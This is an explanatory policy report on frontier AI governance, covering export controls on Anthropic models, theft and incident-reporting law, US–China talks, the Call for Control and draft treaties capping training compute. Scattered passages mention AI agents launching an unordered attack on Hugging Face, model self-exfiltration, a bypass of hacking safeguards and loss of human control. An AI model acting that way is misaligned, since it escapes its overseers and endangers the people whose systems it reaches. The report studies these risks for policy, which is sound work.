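A federal executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary regime for frontier models. Crowell & Moring report that it sets no compute threshold and that the NSA director decides which models it covers. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

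Congress has considered stronger rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of the largest models submit them to a government testing programme before release, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill is mainly about testing what models can do, though the programme could also require developers to hand over a model's weights, which would create another copy to guard. Any federal law might override the state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

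### Export controls

Export controls let the US government decide who may receive a technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied them to model weights for the first time. Its AI diffusion rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

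The rule would have banned companies from sending covered models to unapproved data centres. Its security conditions for some foreign data centres would also have reduced the number of poorly guarded copies. But it would not have required a developer to guard the weights it kept in its home country, and foreign spies would have ignored the licensing requirement.

In June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict access to two models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by "any foreign national", including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,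 Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The directive's legal basis remains unclear. In its statement, Anthropic cited only "national security authorities", and a US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, but neither named a regulation. Commerce can notify a single company by letter that a specific export needs a licence, as it has done with Nvidia's chips, and this directive may have been such a letter. If so, it used "export" more broadly than usual, because the department had previously advised that a foreign customer who only uses software on a remote American server does not receive an export of it. A court might have rejected the directive for that reason, but by 1 July Commerce had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access, as Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores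 Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

The government's reasons are not much clearer. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The directive shows that the US government can have a model switched off within hours, but it did not require Anthropic to protect the weights better.

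### China

China's main AI rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and mainly cover illegal content, training data and users' rights. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Companies that develop models without offering them to the public are exempt, so the Measures do not cover an unreleased model on a developer's own servers.

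The Cybersecurity Law does apply to those servers, because it requires network operators to protect each network according to its importance. Amendments in force since January 2026 added an article on AI that provides for research support and stronger risk monitoring, but they set no specific standard for protecting model weights.

Chinese law requires developers to secure their networks, but regulators have not generally stopped them from publishing weights. Government policy encourages open-source AI, and Moonshot and Z.AI released leading open-weight models in 2026. Beijing could probably use its export controls, which already cover some AI technologies, to stop a release it considered dangerous.

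### Why theft laws deter companies more than states

Trade-secret law gives developers an indirect reason to guard their models. US courts protect a secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it, and EU law has a similar condition. A company that left its weights on an open server could lose the right to sue whoever took them. But "reasonable measures" is a much lower standard than protection against an intelligence service.

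The law is considerably tougher on thieves. In the United States, the ten-year maximum sentence that the former Google engineer Linwei Ding faced for each theft rises to 15 years if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. A company can be fined up to three times the value of the secret, including the development costs it avoided. If a rival stole a model that would have cost $500 million to develop, the fine could reach

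3 × $500 million = $1.5 billion.

The owner can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the rival from using the model. In 2018, Uber gave the self-driving car company Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle a claim over stolen designs. A company with customers and assets in the United States has good reason to avoid such a lawsuit.

A foreign intelligence service has much less to fear. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial in the United States. Such charges can restrict where the accused travel and embarrass their government, but that government can keep using what they took. A company is also hard to deter if its government protects it and it sells little abroad.

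Laws against hacking, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, have the same limit. They also depend on a person's intention, so a prosecutor would struggle to apply them to a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where AI agents carried out an attack that nobody had ordered.

### After a theft

The EU's Code has the clearest rule for reporting stolen weights. It treats exfiltration, including self-exfiltration, as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning about the breach, so a theft that the developer doesn't notice goes unreported.

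Other laws could force disclosure. Companies listed on US exchanges must announce a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, which could apply to a theft from Google or Meta. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report sufficiently serious incidents within hours. Whether stolen weights would qualify depends on how the authorities value them.

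Informing a regulator is only the first step after a model is stolen. None of the AI laws described here explicitly requires the developer to warn other developers who use the same suppliers, or to tell software makers which abilities the thief now has. Nor do they guarantee defenders access to the stolen model so they can look for the flaws it might find. A developer can do these things voluntarily, but its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible.

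The AI laws mostly don't cover people who receive a leaked copy. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

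Older laws cover some recipients of leaked models, but not reliably. In 2012 a US appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from Goldman Sachs, partly because the federal law on stolen goods did not cover intangible code. Congress then tightened the law on trade secrets, under which a person who knowingly acquires a stolen secret can be liable, but only if the information is still secret. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against Andrew Bunner, who had reposted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer a trade secret. A court could reach the same conclusion about model weights shared by torrent.

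## What have governments agreed with one another so far?

Governments have agreed to study frontier AI, discuss it and warn one another of some dangers, but not to limit how capable a model may become. The European Union's rules are the only binding rules on frontier models that several states share, and no AI agreement that includes both the United States and China binds either country.

| Instrument | Binding? | Does it reach frontier development? | United States and China |
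|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, in 27 states | Yes, including protection against theft | Neither, but it covers their companies' models in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | On states that ratify it, once in force | Barely; it exempts most research before release | US signed; China did not |
| Summit declarations (since 2023) | No | They name the risks | Both signed the first; only China signed the 2025 one |
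| Seoul company commitments (2024) | No | Yes, including unreleased weights | Companies from both |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | No | They study and discuss it | Both are UN members; the US opposed the panel |
| Call for Control (2026) | No | It proposes testing and an international institution | Neither |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | No | Only through incidents | Both |

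### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe opened the first treaty devoted to AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. By late 2025 the treaty had more than 15 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but none had ratified it. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it.

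The convention is about how people use AI. A state that joins must, for example, make sure that people can challenge an authority's decision if it was made with an AI system and seriously affects their rights. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each state can choose whether to apply the same duties to all other companies or deal with the risks in some other way.

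The convention does not apply to most frontier development. It excludes national defence, and it covers research and development on systems not yet available for use only if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it on poorly guarded servers for months without the treaty applying. The testing exception might cover an episode like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, but the convention has no inspectors or fines, so it would be up to the developer's own government to act.

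### Summit declarations and promises about weights

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Later summits drew more countries but focused less on frontier risks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both supported a broad declaration that created no obligations.

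Companies have promised more than governments have to prevent the theft of models. In July 2023 seven American developers told the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. That October the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, included weight security in a voluntary code of conduct for developers. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East repeated the promise. They also agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

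That last promise comes closest to an international limit on development, but each company sets its own level and judges whether it has reached that level. The promise on weights is just as loose because it sets no standard of protection.

The G7 returned to the subject in June 2026 at Evian, France. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, the week after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

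### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence once a year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments to discuss that evidence, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly restricted both to non-military AI. When it approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

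Neither body can regulate anyone, but the panel can give governments the shared account of the danger that they would need before negotiating over it. On 21 September 2026, the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel warned that present safeguards were "unravelling", as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

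### The Call for Control

On the same day, at UN headquarters, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal to companies and governments. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
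2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

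When the Call launched, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU had signed it. The countries were Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The Call stayed open to other leaders.

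None of those 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer, so most of the signatories are asking for rules that others would have to enforce. The EU is the exception. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, which can already demand information about a model from any company that offers it in the EU.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites under legal agreements with the states concerned. The Call is much vaguer and doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting, what the assembled states could then do, or who would verify what. It also doesn't mention model weights or theft.

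### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risks since late 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in California. Their officials held the first formal talks in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), citing four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally views an American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

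That November, in Peru, the two presidents nevertheless agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's wording at the time covered only that decision, so AI could still analyse radar data or advise a commander. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence"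 where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account of the meeting, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is less specific. Xi said the countries should strengthen communication on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump named superintelligence among the areas for closer cooperation. Washington had not published its own account by the next day, according to NDTV's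 *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

The most concrete result rests on Bessent's account alone. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

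The US government broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that day promising talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The understanding on military AI may be sincere, but for now it is an oral statement that only one side has described in any detail.

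### Does a stolen model count as an "incident"?

Neither government has published a definition of "incident", so outsiders can't tell whether the theft of a model would count. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel. After the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) still described the channel's scope and operation as unclear.

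Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That wording is broad enough to include a theft. The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had narrower ideas. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

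A spy's theft of a model's weights fits none of these descriptions when it happens, because no agent has acted, nobody has suffered harm and nobody has used the model in an attack. Self-exfiltration fits better, since it would be an accident during research and could put an agent on computers in the other country.

A government might also have practical reasons to keep a theft secret. If Washington suspected Chinese intelligence, a warning would only reveal to the thieves that someone had noticed. A warning makes more sense when a criminal gang has the weights, because both countries could then be targets. Even so, a useful warning would have to describe what the stolen model can do, which would show a rival how far ahead the developer is. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

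He adds that each government would first need a system that makes its own AI companies report serious incidents. The United States does not have one that reliably covers theft, since the state laws require a report on stolen weights only if someone gets hurt. The American official on the channel might therefore not know about a theft.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a more precise agreement in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI could require notification when a model above a certain capability is stolen, though the two sides would have to agree on how to measure capability.

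Even without such a clause, the channel could prevent a misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents accidentally broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A direct line would help if the other side answered, but in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to establish regular contact before a crisis occurs.

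### Who wants limits, and who does not

The United States rejects international control of AI on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI, though he also said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to be careful".

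Supporters of this position argue that an American lead is safer than a treaty. Bessent told CNBC that US laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones secretly did not, defenders would lose access to the best tools. This is a serious objection to any agreement that nobody can check. But a lead protects a country only while its rivals cannot copy its models, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its security does not cover attacks by the most capable states.

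China prefers to work through the UN. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others' progress. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Supporting the UN commits China to little while the UN's AI bodies only study and discuss, and it wins goodwill among developing countries that feel left out.

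China also objects to slowing development. Its companies are some months behind and cannot buy the best American chips, and a freeze at today's level could make that disadvantage permanent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration tightened the chip restrictions again to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Chinese officials who hear an American proposal for restraint in the same week have some reason to suspect a "trap", to use Sullivan's word. But a mutual limit would not necessarily be bad for China, which would be as exposed as anyone to a leaked model or an AI system out of control.

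The middle powers argue that the risks cross borders while the decisions are made elsewhere. Singapore's prime minister Lawrence Wong gave that reason for signing the Call. Many of these governments also want a larger share of the technology. According to a memo described by Uppsala University (2026), a mid-sized economy can either adopt foreign models and depend on the states that control them, or limit adoption and risk falling irreversibly behind. The memo recommends instead that "bridge powers" pool their chips, energy, data and researchers to build their own frontier models.

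The American order of June 2026 shut off Anthropic's newest models even to allies, so the fear of dependence is reasonable. But a new multinational developer would be another organisation with model weights to protect, and it would be spread across several countries whose security services vary in quality. It would also be another party to persuade if the others later wanted to stop development.

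The demand to slow down has come mostly from people in the industry. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field.

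These companies compete with one another, and a pause would suit whichever of them was ahead when it began, which is a reason to check the terms of any pause they propose. It doesn't make their warnings insincere, since the same executives would lose revenue if governments took them at their word. So far governments have not done so. The leaders who signed the Call did not ask for a slowdown, and Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

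### How long such diplomacy takes

Some critics think that seeking a worldwide agreement is itself dangerous. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objected to the Call, arguing that negotiations would take years while companies carried on. He wants governments to enforce existing EU law and hacking laws against the developers now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

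The talks on autonomous weapons support his time estimate. States began to discuss these weapons in 2014 under a UN convention on conventional arms, and set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017. In 2019 they adopted 11 nonbinding guiding principles. The UN secretary-general wanted a treaty by 2026, but in November 2026 states extended the talks to 2028, 14 years after they started. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

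AI developers will not wait for a process like that. If the length of hacking task that frontier models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it would grow over the two years of the extension alone by a factor of

2^(24 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 34.

A text that defined dangerous capability by today's tests would be out of date before anyone signed it.

Other negotiations have gone much faster. In July 1963, after almost five years of failed talks on banning all nuclear tests, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They succeeded by reducing the number of parties to the talks and leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that requires states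 to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

The 1986 convention that followed Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent for the US–China incident channel, because it also involved governments sharing information. It is less encouraging for a limit on development, since no state had to give up a reactor, and governments agreed to the convention only after a disaster.

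## What would a treaty on AI development contain?

Researchers have drafted treaties that governments could adapt if they decided to limit AI development. Most drafts set a limit on the compute used to train a model and differ mainly in what happens above it. Of the four designs compared here, two would ban training above the limit, one would let auditors decide case by case, and one would reserve such training for a single international laboratory. None of the drafts has a clause specifically about leaked models, though one would make it illegal to possess a leaked model above a certain size.

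### Four designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty of 14 articles, which later papers credit to Miotti and Akash Wasil. Member states would prohibit both civilians and armed forces from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who developed or used a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they used. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force, but it would achieve little until the United States and China joined.

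*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let frontier development continue under supervision. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would choose a compute threshold and examine every model above it during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the work paused.

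The proposal is unclear about what happens when an institute can't tell whether a model's risk is acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that it is, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a pause is required only when an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable. Uncertain cases would probably be common, since AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

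In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans at a wide range of mental work.) Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil set the threshold for this moratorium at 10^24 FLOP. A similar plan by Tolga Bilge would reserve all work above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and prohibit any training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

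The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. It would halt frontier development worldwide, potentially for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. In a conference version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for it does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a larger governing council.

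| | Global compute cap | Conditional treaty | MAGIC | US–China coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, or human-level ability | Training compute, perhaps with other measures | Training compute | Training compute, or work that advances towards superintelligence |
| Banned | Development, transfer, possession and use above the cap | Nothing automatically | Advanced development anywhere else | Training above the cap, and some research |
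| Licensed or supervised | Development and use between the two thresholds | All development above the threshold | The laboratory's own work | Training between the two thresholds |
| FLOP thresholds | 10^21 and 10^24 | Institutes would choose one | 10^24 | 10^22 and 10^24; 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Existing models | Illegal above 10^24 | No special rule | The ban is on development | Use allowed, further training limited |
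| Governing body | Yearly conferences, and an agency still to be negotiated | National AI safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | The member states | A council of the US and China, with a technical body |
| Enforcement against members | National law, reports to the UN Security Council | Governments pause the work | Members enforce the moratorium; details left open | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort |
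| Enforcement against non-members | Reports to the Security Council | None specified | Left open | No chips, sanctions, force as a last resort |

### How low is the cap?

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. With about 52 billion parameters in use at each step, Mistral Large 4 would have reached it after

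10^24 ÷ (6 × 52 billion) ≈ 3.2 trillion tokens,

about a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because developers keep finding methods that get more ability out of the same compute. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens they already had.

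The two bans differ on existing models. Miotti makes no exception for them, so a student who had downloaded DeepSeek's V3 would have to delete it. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using such models, partly because developers have already published the weights of many and no one could stop their use. Their rule is more realistic, but it leaves the most capable models available.

A treaty would also have to specify how to count operations. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and they work faster with shorter ones. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Read literally, this would exclude most of the operations in a modern training run, which uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The Scher agreement counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not get under the limit by changing the number format.

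### A register of chips and a cap on training

The Scher agreement would give each member 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and house it in a declared facility. Members would send a new coalition body a register of these chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Before moving chips, they would have to give the body 14 days' notice and get its approval. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move. A broken chip would stay on the register until the body had certified its destruction, so owners could not write off working chips as scrap.

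The size of an unregistered cluster is matched to the training limit. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 useful operations a second. To reach the limit, they would need

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds,

or two years. Someone with a smaller cluster could break the rule, but only very slowly.

The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and halt production wherever it could not track them. This is feasible because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan's status is a diplomatic problem because China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it admits international inspectors without being a party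 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Once the chips are registered, inspectors would check what each chip is being used for and could have it switched off if they couldn't tell. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The coalition could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

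The lower threshold would affect many people who are nowhere near the frontier. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 175 hours. If two eight-chip servers rent for $25 an hour each, the run costs

2 × $25 × 175 = $8,750.

A French university that wanted to spend that much on a translation model could need consent from both the US and Chinese governments. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less burdensome for such users because an application normally counts as approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days.

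### Why restrict research as well?

A compute limit loses its effect as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years, developers could achieve with

10^24 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

what takes 10^24 now, and sixteen unregistered H100s could do that in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

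One response is to keep lowering the limit. Miotti would have states review it at least once a year. In the Scher agreement, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. But each reduction would bring cheaper computers under control, and eventually the limit would apply to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

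The draft treaty would slow the improvement of AI methods by restricting research in four areas: more efficient or more powerful training of general-purpose models, training spread across many sites to escape monitoring, better AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision. The rest would be illegal, and states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in these areas and keep track of where they were employed. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track a large share of them.

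The research ban threatens open science more than any other part of the agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that the ban would be narrow, because people could still work on drug discovery, climate models and other specific applications. They also point to US law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government.

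The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. Governments developed the bomb in secret, but AI researchers have published most of their basic methods, and millions of people have studied them. The US Supreme Court has also never ruled on whether the nuclear secrecy law violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

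A narrow ban would also be hard to apply. If a hospital found a way to train a diagnostic model on half as much data, the same method might well improve a general-purpose model. Safety researchers would face a similar difficulty, because someone who understands better how a model works may also see how to make it more capable. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft avoids some of these disputes with broader restrictions, which cover all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and any method that makes frontier models cheaper to develop or use.

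The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not ban research, which would protect open science. The institutes would instead revise the threshold as methods improved, but better methods could still make the threshold less effective, which a research ban is meant to prevent.

### Publishing, transferring and securing weights

The Scher agreement has no article on publishing, transferring or securing weights. Its ban on publication covers only prohibited research, so a company could apparently publish any model it had trained legally. The closest provisions are meant to keep inspections from causing leaks. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility, and a state may not examine another's model unless the owner agrees. But the technical body can demand a copy of any model trained under supervision, and that copy would also need protection. The body must follow "robust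 security practices", a standard no more precise than the EU's "adequate" protection.

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take before any agreement. These include better security for AI projects and joint standards with China for open-weight models that might help someone build a biological weapon. The agreement itself would not require either.

The agreement would not oblige the owners of existing closed models to guard them, even though a halt would keep the last of these models worth stealing for years. The omission is more understandable for new models, which the cap is supposed to keep fairly weak.

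Miotti mentions information security only as an example of a safeguard for models between his two thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues would require a security audit of every developer above their threshold, possibly by accredited private firms. This requirement is the most useful protection against leaks in any of the drafts, but it sets no standard, such as a RAND level, for developers to meet.

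### Who would be in charge?

The Scher agreement gives most of the power to the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. Together they could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members. The drafters argue that such a small council could act quickly and that the agreement is worthless without these two countries. They are probably right, but the other countries have little reason to regard the arrangement as fair.

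A government that tracks chips and researchers could also use those powers against its domestic opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might end up with unrivalled power. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a much more distant danger.

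In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. It takes most decisions by majority, so the other members could outvote the United States and China together. This would give smaller countries more influence, but it would give the United States and China, whose signatures matter most, less reason to sign.

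MAGIC would concentrate both the technology and the authority over it. Its members would hold models that nobody else was allowed to build, and the countries with the most influence in the laboratory could use them to gain an advantage. Scholefield and colleagues rejected any exemption for an international laboratory. They would leave decisions with national institutes, but a government would then often judge its own country's most valuable companies.

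### What if a member cheats or leaves?

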